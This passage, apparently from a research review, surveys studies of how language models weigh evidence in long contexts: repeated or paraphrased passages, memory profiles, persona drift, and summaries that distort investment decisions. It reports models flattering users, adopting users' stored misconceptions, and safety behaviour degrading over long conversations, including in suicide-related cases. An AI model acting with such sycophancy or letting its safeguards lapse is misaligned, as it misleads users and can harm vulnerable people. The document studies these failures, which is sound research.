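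In every model except GPT-4, passages more similar in meaning to the question had much higher win rates. Readability made no difference. The researchers then edited the passages that supported a yes answer to see which changes affected the win rate. Adding an opening sentence stating that the text was about the question raised it substantially. Adding scientific references or making the tone more objective, which people tend to find convincing, had little effect or reduced it.

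This preference could make a leading question more powerful. If the manager with the supplier contracts asks why suppliers can raise prices without notice, her wording resembles passages that claim they can, so it might influence both which passages the search finds and which one the model follows. Wan and colleagues varied the passages but not the questions, so their experiment doesn't test this. Their searches also suggest that a slanted query does not fully determine which evidence is found. A search for "aspartame is safe", for example, still returned documents arguing that it is unsafe, and the results for opposite statements overlapped considerably.

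*MillStone* (2025), a study of how open-minded models are, reports that a prompt's phrasing has a major influence on the opinions they express. It also criticises ConflictingQA for using prompts that may strongly bias the response. One of that dataset's questions, "Are electric cars really green?", seems to invite doubt. A controlled test would give a model the same passages with a neutral question and with versions slanted towards each side, but none of the experiments described above does this. VeyraBench's false-premise questions come closest, but they involved no competing passages.

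### Majorities

When a question has only two to four passages, adding one to either side changes the balance considerably. The preprint *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (Naphade, 2026) used larger sets. Its dataset, GroupQA, has 1,635 disputed yes-or-no questions, with an average of 9.2 web passages, or about 3,500 words, per question. The sides are almost even, averaging 4.54 passages for yes and 4.67 for no.

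Given all the passages, the four main models agreed with the majority on 68–73% of the questions. This doesn't prove that they followed the majority, because their answers without the passages may often have matched it already. Only 10–22% of their answers changed when they were given the passages.

The average probability of "yes" rose in all four models, from 0.551 to 0.629 in DeepSeek-R1-8B but by only 0.001 in Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Slightly more passages supported "no", so the rise looks like a bias towards "yes", but it could also be a justified response to stronger evidence. The models that labelled the passages rated 14% of those supporting "yes" as strong and only 5% of those supporting "no", although Naphade considers these ratings too subjective to use in the experiments.

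Naphade also concludes that larger models are more resistant to evidence, and reports an average shift of only 0.0074 for Llama 3.1 70B. This average is supposed to measure the size of each shift regardless of direction, but it almost equals the difference between the model's average probabilities before and after reading (0.681 and 0.688), in which shifts towards yes and no cancel out. A curve fitted to ten other measurements gives a shift of about 0.18 for a model with 1 billion parameters and 0.12 for one with 70 billion. This suggests that the shift declines gradually with model size and that large models still respond to evidence.

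An answer supported by fewer passages is sometimes also correct. A question about Michael Jordan's year of birth could refer to the basketball player or the computer scientist. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (Wang, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) introduced RAMDocs, a set of 500 ambiguous questions with an average of 5.5 passages each. A response counts as correct only if it includes every valid answer and none that appears only in the false passages. With all the passages in one prompt, Llama 3.3 70B scored 32.6%, GPT-4o mini 25.0% and Qwen2.5 72B 20.6%.

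The researchers then used 200 questions with two valid answers, giving one answer a single supporting passage and the other between one and three. Llama's performance fell by up to 8% as the support became more uneven, which they attribute to the model leaving out the answer with less support.

False passages lowered performance far more. When Wang and colleagues included one passage supporting each valid answer and added up to three supporting a false answer, performance fell by 46%. However, a response that lists both valid answers and the false one also counts as wrong. The drop therefore shows that false claims entered the responses, but not that the model abandoned the correct answers for the one with the most passages. The total number of passages also rose with the share of false ones.

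As a remedy, the researchers gave each passage to a separate copy of the model. The copies answered independently and then debated for up to three rounds, and another copy summarised the discussion. This raised Llama's score from 27.3% to 43.1% on FaithEval, a different test with false passages, but by only 1.8 points on RAMDocs. GPT-4o mini scored higher on FaithEval with no passages (31%) than with all of them in one prompt (21%).

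### Repeated claims

Agreement among most passages is weaker evidence when those passages all repeat one source. Naphade tested whether models account for this by giving them up to ten passages that all contradicted their prior belief. The passages were either distinct or paraphrases of a single passage. The table shows the percentage of answers that changed and the average number of passages needed to change those answers.

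| Model | Changed, distinct | Changed, paraphrased | Needed, distinct | Needed, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 67.6 | 76.5 | 1.52 | 2.01 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 63.7 | 75.6 | 1.44 | 2.24 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 62.9 | 69.8 | 1.27 | 1.67 |
| Qwen3-32B | 67.3 | 73.7 | 1.34 | 1.95 |

Paraphrases changed more answers than distinct passages did in every model, by 6 to 12 points, even though they added no independent evidence. Repetition might not be the only cause, since a paraphrase may also be clearer than an extract from a web page. But it took more paraphrases than distinct passages to change an answer, perhaps partly because the paraphrases changed answers that the distinct passages had not.

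Exact copies seem to matter less. The preprint *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness* (2026) describes an earlier experiment, CUE-R, in which duplicating a passage word for word left overall correctness unchanged. Models might recognise exact copies more easily than paraphrases. However, CUE-R measured correctness on factual questions, while GroupQA measured changes of opinion on disputed ones. According to the preprint, neither experiment separates the effect of repetition from that of prior belief.

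*Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026), another preprint, used invented people, buildings and organisations, which largely removed the influence of the models' prior beliefs. The researchers gave each of thirteen open models 7,440 pairs of tables that disagreed on one fact, such as a person's date of birth. They measured how the models' answers changed when they labelled each table with an invented source. Most models preferred government sources to newspapers, and both to individuals and social media users.

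Repeating the claim from a less credible source could reverse these preferences. Schuster and colleagues distinguish such repetition from agreement among several sources, which can be evidence if the sources are independent. Additional training reduced the effect of repetition by up to 79.2% while preserving at least 72.5% of the original source preferences.

In a separate test, the models could also reply that the question couldn't be answered, which is the sensible response to two contradictory tables with no sources. Qwen2.5 32B gave this option an average probability of 59.4%, but OLMo-2 7B gave it only 0.2%. A model that rarely abstains has to choose one of the tables, so even a weak cue can decide its answer.

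A simpler remedy is to tell the model to count copies only once. The preprint *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (2026) finds that such an instruction can also weaken evidence that is not a copy. It cites an earlier result in which statements about sources reduced the influence of distinct documents by 0.04 to 0.12 in log-odds. For a claim with a probability near 50%, that is a difference of one to three percentage points. Another option is to give the model only one passage from each original source.

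### The number of passages

Adding passages usually also adds evidence or changes the balance of views, so Xie and colleagues kept one passage on each side and added one, two or three irrelevant ones. ChatGPT gave its prior answer in 46.7%, 46.0% and 45.6% of cases, and the alternative in 49.7%, 50.9% and 48.8%. The extra passages did not push it towards either side. The share of Llama 2 7B's answers taken from the irrelevant text rose from 2.6% to 13.1%, which is a loss of accuracy but not a shift towards its prior belief. Three irrelevant passages are far too few to show what happens when the context window is nearly full.

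*The Evidence-Saturation Point of Large Language Models*, a working paper Rentschler released in July 2026, looks for the best number of passages to give a model. In its pilot, seven models received 0, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 or 13 relevant fragments of evidence, or the full set, across five types of task, including factual questions and questions with conflicting evidence.

The reported saturation point, k*, is the number of fragments that gives the most correct answers. Despite the title, it is not the point at which a model's answers stop changing. A model could keep changing its answers after k* and become less accurate, or settle on a wrong answer before k*.

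The number of fragments with which a model did best, k*, varied widely, even between tasks for the same model. GPT-5.5 Pro did best with 3 fragments on questions that required combining facts, 8 on factual questions and the full set on conflicting evidence. On the conflict task, five of the seven models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-4o, did best with the full set, while Qwen 2.5 7B did best with 2 fragments. These results don't suggest that more evidence generally makes models worse at resolving conflicts.

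Each combination of model and task had only six invented cases, so a single answer changes accuracy by about 17 points and could easily move k*. Ties are also likely with so few cases, and k* means little when several amounts of evidence work equally well. Rentschler presents the values as pilot results, reports no confidence intervals, and warns that drift can occur even when correctness doesn't change.

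### Short passages among long ones

The length of the relevant passage also matters. In *Lost in the Haystack*, Bianchi, Koretsky and colleagues (2025) gave seven models a passage containing the answer among distractors on similar topics, usually totalling about 20,000 tokens. The shortest of the passage's three versions contained just enough to answer the question, and the longer two added explanation or supporting material. The questions covered biomedicine, general knowledge and mathematics.

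Longer passages led to more correct answers in all three subjects. On the biomedical questions, Gemini 2.0 Flash answered 48% correctly with the short version, 62% with the medium one and 73% with the long one. GPT-4o improved from 77% with the short version to 98% with the long one. Without distractors, Gemini scored 96% with either the short or the long version, so the short one contained enough information.

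Accuracy also depended more on position when the passage was short. Gemini's accuracy fell from 94% when the short version came first to 33% when it was near the end, compared with a fall from 84% to 65% for the long version. On the mathematics questions, the advantage of long passages persisted with up to about 75,000 tokens of distractors.

Length may not be the only reason for the advantage. In the biomedical test, the long version included the database rows behind the answer, so it stated the key facts more than once. Bianchi and colleagues also note that a longer passage takes up a larger share of the context, which could matter separately from its absolute length.

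Models may therefore overlook brief counter-evidence. If ten pages of marketing material describe a product as safe and one sentence in a test report mentions a fault, the model may miss the fault and confirm that the product is safe. This is an inference, because the distractors in the experiment neither contained the answer nor argued for a different one. A short passage supporting a claim should be just as easy to miss, so the effect would favour confirmation only where counter-evidence tends to be shorter than the claims it contradicts.

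### Passages scored in a batch

Some systems use a model to score passages for relevance before another model answers from them. *AI Can Be Cognitively Biased* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested whether the first passages in a batch affect the scores of later ones, an effect known as threshold priming. The experiment used ten search queries from a public collection whose passages already had reference relevance scores from 0 to 3. Each batch began with four or eight passages whose reference scores were either all 3 or all 0, followed by four or eight passages with a reference score of 2. These later passages were the same in both versions of the batch.

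GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 13B generally scored the later passages lower after highly relevant passages than after irrelevant ones. For a query about the life cycle of fleas, with eight passages in each part, GPT-4 gave the later passages an average score of 1.01 after relevant passages and 2.11 after irrelevant ones. The paper uses the names GPT-4 and GPT-4o interchangeably, so the exact model is unclear. This is a contrast effect, like the one that may explain why the models in *AMEL* approved more items after a run of bad ones.

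Unlike the shifts in *AMEL*, the effect grew with the number of earlier items. Averaged over the ten queries, with eight later passages in each case, GPT-4's gap between the two versions rose from 0.50 to 0.77 points when the number of earlier passages doubled from four to eight. GPT-3.5's rose from 0.38 to 0.56. Llama 2 70B showed the contrast with four earlier and four later passages, but with eight of each, its scores were about 0.05 points higher after relevant passages, a reversal that barely reached statistical significance (p = 0.049).

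A system that discards low-scoring passages could drop a useful one before the answering model sees it, just because it came after several excellent ones. The order of the batch determines whether this removes support or counter-evidence. Chen and colleagues recommend having the model score the same passages several times in random orders.

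## Evidence from real users, stored memory and deployed systems

In the experiments above, researchers chose or wrote the text that filled the context. A real user's history mixes coursework, recipes, code and quarrels with friends, and it reveals a good deal about the person without necessarily stating an opinion on the next question. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, a paper from the CHI conference on human-computer interaction, Jain, Park and colleagues (2026) tested whether such a history makes models more agreeable.

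### Two weeks of conversation

Thirty-eight students from 11 US colleges used the researchers' chatbot for about two weeks in place of their usual one. It ran on GPT 4.1 Mini and kept each student's messages in one continuous conversation. The average student sent 90 queries and built up 34,416 tokens of context, with individual totals ranging from about 4,400 to 116,000.

Jain and colleagues then asked five models for personal advice. They chose ten posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had blamed the writer in every case. In one post, the writer goes to a hotel and leaves a friend at an airport during a 17-hour delay. The researchers define agreement sycophancy as mirroring the user's positive self-image too much, through agreement or flattery. In this test, they counted an answer as sycophantic if it did not even hint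 that the user had done something wrong. GPT-4o classified the answers and matched the majority view of three human readers 81.5% of the time.

Each model answered with no context and with three kinds of context:

- Synthetic context consisted of unrelated conversations about facts and writing tasks, which the researchers joined together to match the length of a student's history.
- User context was the student's actual conversation.
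- The memory profile was a description of the student, at most 20 sentences long, that a model had drawn from that conversation.

For each model and type of context, the researchers fitted a linear regression. In simplified form it is

y = β₁ × context + adjustments + scenario effect + error.

Here y is 1 if the answer found no fault and 0 if it found fault, and "context" is 1 if the model received context and 0 otherwise. The adjustments let the effect of context vary with the student's gender and politics and, for two models, with how well the model had understood the student's personality.

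Because y can only be 0 or 1, β₁ is a difference between two shares. The paper's "+45%" for Gemini 2.5 Pro with a memory profile therefore means 45 percentage points, and its "+15%" for Llama 4 Scout with synthetic context means 15 points. Strictly, β₁ is the change for students who were neither men nor liberal. Weighting the published coefficients by the group's make-up gives an average increase of about 42 points for Gemini, from 30% to a little over 70%.

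The table shows how often each model found no fault when given no context, and how many percentage points that rate changed with each type of context. Changes in brackets were not statistically significant.

| Model | No context | Synthetic | User conversation | Memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | (−0.6) | (+2.1) | +32.7 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +5.3 | +4.5 | +16.4 |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | −8.8 | (+4.9) | (+2.8) |
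| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +9.2 | +11.7 | +45.0 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +15.2 | +24.7 | (−6.3) |

The synthetic column comes closest to a test of saturation drift, because the added text has nothing to do with the student or the quarrel. Agreement rose in three models, stayed level in Claude Sonnet 4 and fell in GPT 5.1. Llama's figure is the least reliable, because it produced gibberish with 55% of the synthetic contexts, such as answering a request for advice with "You are Llama 4". The researchers excluded those contexts, which left 17 of the 38.

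These results are about whether context is present, not how long it is. Every comparison is with an empty context, and the regression has no term for the number of tokens, although the longest history was about 26 times the shortest. Comparing students with long and short histories in the same data would be useful. The average history would fill only about 3% of a million-token window.

There were also only ten scenarios, and the expected answer was always that the user had done something wrong, so a rise could reflect poorer judgement as well as a lean towards the user. ChatGPT had shortened the posts and turned romantic partners into friends, which may have removed the details that led the forum to blame the writer. One rewritten scenario asks whether it is wrong to want some quiet after work when a friend's guests stay until 7 pm, and many sensible people would say no. The rewriting makes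 the absolute rates hard to interpret, but it affects the changes between contexts less because every context used the same scenarios.

### Why a short profile had the largest effect

The largest increases came from the memory profile, which was far shorter than the conversation behind it, so length can't fully explain the agreement that Jain and colleagues measured. For Claude Sonnet 4, a student's full conversation made almost no difference, while a 20-sentence profile of the same student added 33 points.

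This looks like compression bias, but the two conditions differed in more than length. The prompt used to create the profile asked for the student's personality, so the profile left out most of what the conversation was about. The model that received the profile was also told to use those personality traits in its response, while the model that received the full conversation got no such instruction. Jain and colleagues suggest that the instruction may matter more than the context. Adding the same instruction to the full conversation would test this. The researchers also had to build their own profiles because developers don't give outside programs access to the memory features of commercial chatbots.

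The researchers measured a second behaviour, perspective sycophancy, in which a model frames information to suit the user's outlook without necessarily endorsing anything the user has said. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT 4.1 Mini each explained policies on ten political topics, such as immigration and taxes, with and without the student's conversation as context. The students rated on a four-point scale how closely each explanation matched their own views.

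Adding the conversation made no significant difference on average, but it did when the model had worked out the student's politics. Students rated the model's guess at their views from −2 (very inaccurate) to +2 (very accurate), and each extra point was associated with a rise in the match of 0.20 for Claude and 0.12 for GPT 4.1 Mini. Compared with no guess, a very accurate one corresponds to a rise of about 0.4 for Claude and 0.25 for GPT 4.1 Mini. Some of this could come from students who rate everything generously, because the regression has no term for the accuracy of the guess when the model answers without context. But the changes in individual students' ratings show the same pattern, which generosity alone would not produce.

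Agreement in the advice task did not depend on how well the model understood the student. Models gave more flattering advice after unrelated text or a personality sketch, but they matched a student's politics only when the conversation had revealed them. The two behaviours seem to depend on different features of the context.

### Misconceptions kept in memory

A stored profile can also carry a user's mistakes into later conversations. *Recalling Too Well* (Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues, 2026), a preprint from the company Writer, measured this with MIST, a benchmark of 598 questions on science, medicine and everyday morality. For each question, a language model invented a plausible misconception, and two models then acted out a conversation between an assistant and a user who held it. In the preprint's example, the user thinks a healthy knee bends to 115 degrees at most, and the later question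 offers both 115 and the correct figure of 135.

The answering model received either the whole conversation or the notes that one of three commercial memory systems (Mem0, MemOS or Zep) had extracted from it. For the moral questions, the table shows how often, in percent, a model that had answered correctly without any context switched to the user's mistaken option.

| Model | Full conversation | Mem0 | MemOS | Zep |
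|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 6.1 | 41.0 | 34.6 | 17.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.6 | 40.2 | 22.3 | 15.9 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 6.4 | 55.3 | 47.9 | 21.0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 16.2 | 69.8 | 61.1 | 31.8 |
| MiniMax 2.5 | 9.1 | 46.7 | 30.6 | 17.3 |

These conversations were about 300 words long, so the models' context windows were almost empty in every condition. Claude Sonnet 4.6 adopted the user's mistake on about 3 questions in 200 after reading the conversation and on about 80 in 200 after reading Mem0's notes on it.

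The effect on science and medicine was smaller. GPT-5.2's rate of switching to the mistaken option rose from 4.9% with the full conversation to 7.8% with Mem0, and Qwen 3.5's rose from 7.1% to 17.9%. Unlike the moral figures, these contain an inconsistency. Every switch abandons a correct answer, so the abandonment rate should be at least as high as the switching rate, but the preprint reports 5.6% abandonment and 7.8% switching for GPT-5.2 with Mem0.

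Bensal and colleagues trace the effect to the loss of the assistant's corrections, which Mem0 and MemOS tend to leave out because they extract their notes mainly from the user's messages. Suppose the manager with the supplier contracts says in March that suppliers can raise prices at will, and the assistant points to a clause that forbids it. If the system stores only her remark, a model given the note in June gets her claim without the correction.

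Simulated conversations in which the assistant behaved differently support this explanation. When the assistant criticised the user's moral misconception instead of supporting it, GPT-5.2's rate fell from 24.8% to 15.7% with Zep, which keeps the assistant's side of the conversation, but only from 43.7% to 42.1% with Mem0. When the user also accepted the criticism, the rate with Mem0 fell to 6.9%, presumably because the retraction was now in the user's own words.

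The preprint also separates the notes from the prompt that presents them, which Jain and colleagues could not do. On the moral questions, the rates were:

| Text supplied | Minimal prompt | Memory system's prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Full conversation | 12.6% | 21.4% |
| Extracted notes | 27.7% | 31.2% |

Replacing the conversation with notes added 15 points without the memory prompt and 10 with it. The memory prompt added 9 points when used with the conversation and 3.5 when used with the notes. Both the notes and the prompt contribute, so the instruction in Jain and colleagues' profile condition probably explains some of their result, though perhaps not all of it.

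In their abstract, the researchers attribute the bias to "lossy compression", but when they replaced the notes with summaries of various lengths, they found no significant correlation between the degree of shortening and sycophancy. Summaries as a group produced less sycophancy than the notes did. The bias seems to depend on which parts of a conversation are kept rather than how much is kept.

Unlike most of the studies in the earlier sections, MIST includes users who are right. In one version, the user held the correct view and the assistant supported it, and the researchers counted how often GPT-5.2 corrected an answer it had previously got wrong. On the moral questions, it did so 72.3% of the time with the full conversation and 86.7% with Mem0. When the user was mistaken and the assistant was equally supportive, GPT-5.2 adopted the error 15.5% of the time with the full conversation and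 43.7% with Mem0. If adopting a true claim counts as a hit (H) and adopting a false one as a false alarm (F), d' is 1.6 with the full conversation and 1.3 with Mem0, while c moves from +0.2 to −0.5. Most of the change is therefore a greater tendency to accept the user's claim, with a smaller loss of sensitivity. These estimates are rough because GPT-5.2 had initially got only about ten of the moral questions wrong.

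Bensal and colleagues tried three remedies on GPT-5.2 with Mem0. A warning that stored notes may contain opinions or misconceptions reduced the rate on moral questions from 41.0% to 26.5%. Having Mem0 also extract notes from the assistant's messages reduced it to 20.3%. Replacing the notes with an ordinary summary that recorded who said what, at 15–25% of the original length, reduced it to 12.8%, still about twice the rate with the full conversation. The warning lowered accuracy on a test of recalling facts from long dialogues from 73.6% to 72.6%, while the other two remedies raised it to about 75%.

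The conversations were synthetic, and the memory systems were commercial services as of March 2026, so later versions may behave differently. Other benchmarks support the same conclusion. *PersistBench* (2026) ran five models on 200 queries with and without a user's stored memories, and found substantially less sycophancy without them. The failure rate without memories was still about 30%, although the judge model could see the memories in both conditions and may have mistaken coincidental agreement for sycophancy. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) tests whether a model ignores, restricts, updates or uses a stored memory when it should. This is a fairer standard than avoiding memory altogether, since a user's allergy should influence a recipe but not an answer about chemistry.

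### Advice, debate and the model's role

Information about a user can also make a model less accepting of the user's view. In the March preprint *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, Kelley and Riedl (2026) gave nine models a short description of an invented user, with traits such as age, education and personality. The traits were random, so they had no systematic connection to the question. GPT-4o mini compared each personalised answer with one from the same model without the description. A result of 50% means no difference.

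For 250 requests for personal advice, the judge found the personalised answer more emotionally validating in 65.8% of cases, more hedged in 70.0%, and more accepting of the user's framing of the problem in only 26.8%. With personalisation, the models were gentler in tone but more likely to challenge the premise of the question, so a study that measured only warmth would have reported a rise in sycophancy.

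Personalisation had the opposite effect in debates, where each model defended a position and the user then strongly agreed or disagreed. The personalised reply was more open to the user's opinion in 70.4% of comparisons. Kelley and Riedl suggest that a model treats facts about a person as material for a diagnosis when advising, and as a reason to accommodate the person when arguing with a peer. The results fit this idea, but the tasks also differed in other ways, and the researchers did not test different roles on the same question.

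They also tested whether the extra text alone could be responsible. For Qwen3 235B, adding neutral text left openness to a disagreeing user at 50.0%, while adding only demographic details raised it to 83.5%. The neutral-text result rules out a general effect of a slightly longer prompt, but it provides little evidence about prompts that nearly fill the context window.

In ten-round debates between two copies of the same Qwen model, the odds that the defender had abandoned its position rose by about 65% with each round. Knowing the challenger's traits made no significant difference. The defender gave way significantly more often when the challenger based its arguments on invented personal experience. As in Geng and colleagues' persuasion experiments, the rise can't be attributed to length alone.

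Kelley and Riedl's descriptions did not change how much responsibility the models assigned to the user (50.3%), which seems to conflict with Jain and colleagues' finding that profiles made three of five models much less likely to find fault. Both studies used posts from the same Reddit forum, but their models and measures differed. Kelley and Riedl also gave no instruction on how to use the description, which is further reason to suspect that the personalisation prompt contributed to Jain and colleagues' result.

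### Changes of manner in long coding sessions

The longest real sessions researchers have examined come from programming. The preprint *CONTEXTECHO* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used 57 sessions donated by 29 people, mostly software work with the coding agents Claude Code and Codex CLI. The longest had 2,484 user turns. The researchers copied a session at various points, asked the copy an unrelated question, and then discarded the copy so that the question could not affect the rest of the session.

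Their subject is persona drift, a change in how a model speaks as an assistant. A typical question is about the model's favourite programming language. A model that says it has no preferences scores up to 3, and one that names Python and is enthusiastic about it scores close to 0. The main measure is the difference between the score after a real session and the score after meaningless filler with the same length and turn structure.

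The questions are about the model itself and contain no claim for it to endorse, so they do not measure agreement. A model could drift far on this scale and still be just as likely to contradict the user. The study is relevant for its findings on length, timing and compaction.

With one representative session, the gap was at least 0.30 points in either direction for 17 of 23 models. Since the filler was as long as the real text, length alone can't explain this. Across the 57 sessions, the gap was already present at the first of ten checkpoints and declined slightly afterwards. The main measurements used a fixed window of about 30,000 characters, which could have hidden a cumulative effect, but a repeat with the complete text gave the same pattern. Text from unrelated sessions shifted the models' manner about as much as the session's own history.

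Compaction also made little difference to the gap. Over 169 compactions, the gap changed by an average of −0.03 points, within the 0.08-point margin the researchers had set in advance as negligible. A summary can therefore preserve a change in manner even if it loses some of the user's instructions.

The size of the drift is uncertain. In the full set of sessions, the main judge model found an average gap of 0.165 points, but judges from five model families disagreed on whether the average was positive or negative. They agreed more on which models drifted most. In an extension from September 2026, Claude Opus 5 had a gap of 1.20 points and GPT-6 had almost none.

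A reminder of about 78 tokens restored nearly all the models to high scores. It told them that they have no aesthetic preferences and no opinions about the user, which is close to giving them the answers to the test. Ding and colleagues describe the reminder as a general reset, not a specific fix for drift.

### What developers have reported

In August 2025, after the parents of a teenager who had died by suicide sued OpenAI, the company acknowledged that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows longer. It gave an example, quoted that month in the Ars Technica article *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is “helping people when they need it most”*. ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when a user first mentions suicidal intent, but after many messages it might give an answer that violates its safeguards.

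The quoted passage gives no rates or conversation lengths. It describes a failure to refuse or redirect, which can involve agreeing with the user, such as by endorsing their hopelessness, but can also mean supplying dangerous information without endorsing anything.

In May 2026, OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* announced changes that help the model notice risk as it emerges over time. Quantum Zeitgeist's *OpenAI Improves ChatGPT to Recognize Harmful Intent Over Time* reports that safe responses by GPT-5.5 Instant improved by 39% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 52% in cases of harm to others. Without the starting rates, these percentages don't show how often the model still failed. The article also reports that "safety summaries" scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy in more than 4,000 evaluations. If such a summary preserves a warning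 sign from early in a conversation, compression could make a model less compliant, the opposite of what the memory systems did in MIST.

Anthropic tests its models on multi-turn conversations as well as single messages. *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 1*, a commentary on one of the company's safety reports, says that 99.7% of responses on self-harm were harmless for single messages, compared with 82% for longer conversations, which it adds tend to be fairly short. The lower figure may reflect harder cases rather than longer ones, because a conversation can build up to a harmful request gradually. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5's multi-turn behaviour is in line with that of Opus 4.8.

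Developers also test directly for sycophancy, which Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.5 System Card* lists among the subjects of its alignment assessment. An overall sycophancy score can't reveal saturation drift, because it could improve from one model to the next even if both models still agreed with users more as the context grew longer.

### Users' accounts of long sessions

Jain and colleagues cite a *New York Times* report about a man who came to believe, over 300 hours of conversation with ChatGPT, that he had discovered a new mathematical formula and was a real-life superhero.

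*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examined the chat logs of 19 people with such experiences, about 391,000 messages in 4,761 conversations. Nine of the logs involved pseudoscientific theories, such as faster-than-light travel. GPT-4o accounted for 81.0% of the conversations, but sycophancy and delusions also appeared in those with GPT-5. The median conversation had 14 messages and the mean was about 82, so a minority of very long conversations contained a large share of the messages.

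Logs are better evidence than recollections, because a researcher can read what the model wrote. But every participant had been through such a spiral, so the logs can't show how often long conversations lead to one. It is also unclear whether the length of a conversation makes it delusional or whether users talk for longer because they have become absorbed in the delusion.

*Silent Replacement* (Bryan, 2026), a blog post from August, describes a less serious case. Over several hours, Bryan gave Meta's assistant about ten technical documents and asked for criticism. At first the assistant found a real ambiguity in one of them. As Bryan added essays and professional history, it began to relate everything to Bryan's main project, and even treated a story about dial-up modem support as a metaphor for the project's design. Its replies were enthusiastic but increasingly shallow. Later the assistant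 seemed to have lost the documents altogether, but it still discussed them confidently.

Bryan concludes that the company had silently replaced the running model with a new instance that could see only the visible chat. The post gives no direct evidence of this, and an AI model drafted the text from Bryan's transcripts and notes. Even the growing enthusiasm, which resembles saturation drift, has several other possible explanations that an account like this can't rule out:

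- The company may have updated the model or sent later messages to a different one. Users of a chat service usually can't check which model wrote each reply.
- The service may have truncated or compacted the conversation without telling the user. The model would then have been working from a short context, so its behaviour would say nothing about a full one.
- The user may remember selectively. Someone who is annoyed by flattery in the fourth hour may overlook similar flattery in the first, and people rarely write about long sessions that went well.
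- The user may have steered the model. Bryan moved from technical specifications to personal material and finally asked for the assistant's thoughts on "my project", which invites a warmer and less critical reply than a request to find errors.

A saved transcript would let a researcher test some of these explanations. The researcher could give a fixed version of the model the first hour of the conversation, then the first two hours and so on, and ask it to assess the same flawed document each time. Repeating the test with filler of equal length would show whether the conversation's content caused the behaviour. But a transcript contains only the visible messages. If the service had added a memory profile or replaced earlier turns with a summary, the replay would give the model a different context from the one that produced the behaviour.

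## Experiments on summaries used in place of the source

When a summary replaces a document or a conversation, the model can use only the evidence that remains in the summary. Suppose an insurer has a file of 20 items on whether a factory fire was an accident. Twelve items suggest an accident and eight suggest arson. The insurer starts with even odds, and the items are independent, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.5 in favour of the side it supports. The final odds of an accident are 1.5^12/1.5^8 = 1.5^4, or about 5 to 1, which is a probability of about 84%.

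A model then summarises the file in ten items, nine of which suggest an accident. The odds of an accident rise to 1.5^8, or about 26 to 1, and the probability to about 96%. The insurer's doubt falls from 16% to 4%, even though every sentence in the summary is true.

Losing half the file at random would usually have the opposite effect. The most likely random selection has six items for an accident and four for arson, which puts the probability of an accident at only 69%. A random selection would contain nine or more items for an accident only about 1% of the time. Random loss therefore tends to weaken a conclusion, and a method that regularly strengthens it must be selecting evidence from one side.

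The usual tests of summaries can miss this. Even a perfect check for hallucinations, which are statements without support in the source, would pass the insurer's summary. The preprint *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) describes findings that people often prefer model-written summaries to human ones, and that the model-written ones contain fewer hallucinations. It also warns that models used as judges can favour their own writing.

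### Investment decisions before and after compression

The preprint *When Summaries Distort Decisions* tests whether decisions based on a compressed source differ from those based on the full source. Its sources are 300 management discussions from quarterly reports and 297 transcripts of earnings calls, in which executives present results to investors. They come from companies in the S&P 100, an index of large US firms, during the first three quarters of fiscal 2025.

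Two decision models, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5, read either the source or a compressed version and gave probabilities for three labels: bearish, neutral and bullish. The researchers averaged three readings of each text and took the most probable label as the decision. A "flip" occurs when the compressed version leads to a different decision from the source. They also calculated the total variation distance,

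TVD = ½ Σ |p_c(v) − p_s(v)|,

where p_s(v) is the probability of label v after reading the source and p_c(v) is its probability after reading the compressed version. TVD runs from 0 to 1 and registers shifts that are too small to change the decision.

A decision model can also make a different decision when given the same text again, so the researchers measured how often this happened. The table shows the percentage of decisions that changed, averaged over the two decision models. Every compressed version was about 4–5% as long as its source.

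| Text supplied | Quarterly reports | Earnings calls |
|---|---|---|
| Full source, read again | 7.0 | 5.7 |
| Summary, naive prompt | 31.5 | 24.9 |
| Summary, contextual prompt | 21.2 | 22.1 |
| Two models' summaries merged | 25.6 | 21.7 |
| Agentic Context Compression | 19.5 | 19.9 |
| Extraction with LongLLMLingua | 43.0 | 40.8 |
| Extraction with LLMLingua | 49.8 | 59.7 |

With the naive prompt, which asks only for the most material facts, summaries changed decisions more than four times as often as rereading did. The extraction tools did worst, perhaps because they had to delete about 24 of every 25 tokens and could not rephrase the rest. When the researchers raised the summary limit from 5 to 40 bullet points on 150 documents, the average TVD fell, but decisions still flipped much more often than they did on rereading.

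### Facts without their caveats

The researchers trace some of these flips to decontextualisation, in which a summary keeps a fact but drops the details needed to interpret it. They split each source into short factual statements and had a model label each one as a headline, context (such as caveats, comparisons and offsetting signals) or boilerplate. Context made up 25% of the facts in the quarterly reports but only 9% of those in the naive summaries. The loss was smaller for earnings calls, which are shorter, so more of their facts fit into the same number of bullet points.

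To test whether the missing context mattered, the researchers took summaries that had flipped decisions and added some of the omitted facts. For quarterly reports, adding context restored the original decision in 37% of cases. Adding the same number of boilerplate or randomly chosen facts restored it in 16–19%, so the benefit didn't come only from added text. For earnings calls, the figures were 33% with context and 19–27% with the other facts. Missing context therefore explains some flips, but adding it back did not restore most decisions.

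The contextual prompt, an instruction to include the omitted context, reduced the flip rate on quarterly reports by about a third at the same summary length. On earnings calls, where the summaries had omitted less context, the reduction was under three percentage points and not statistically significant.

### Different compressors, different views

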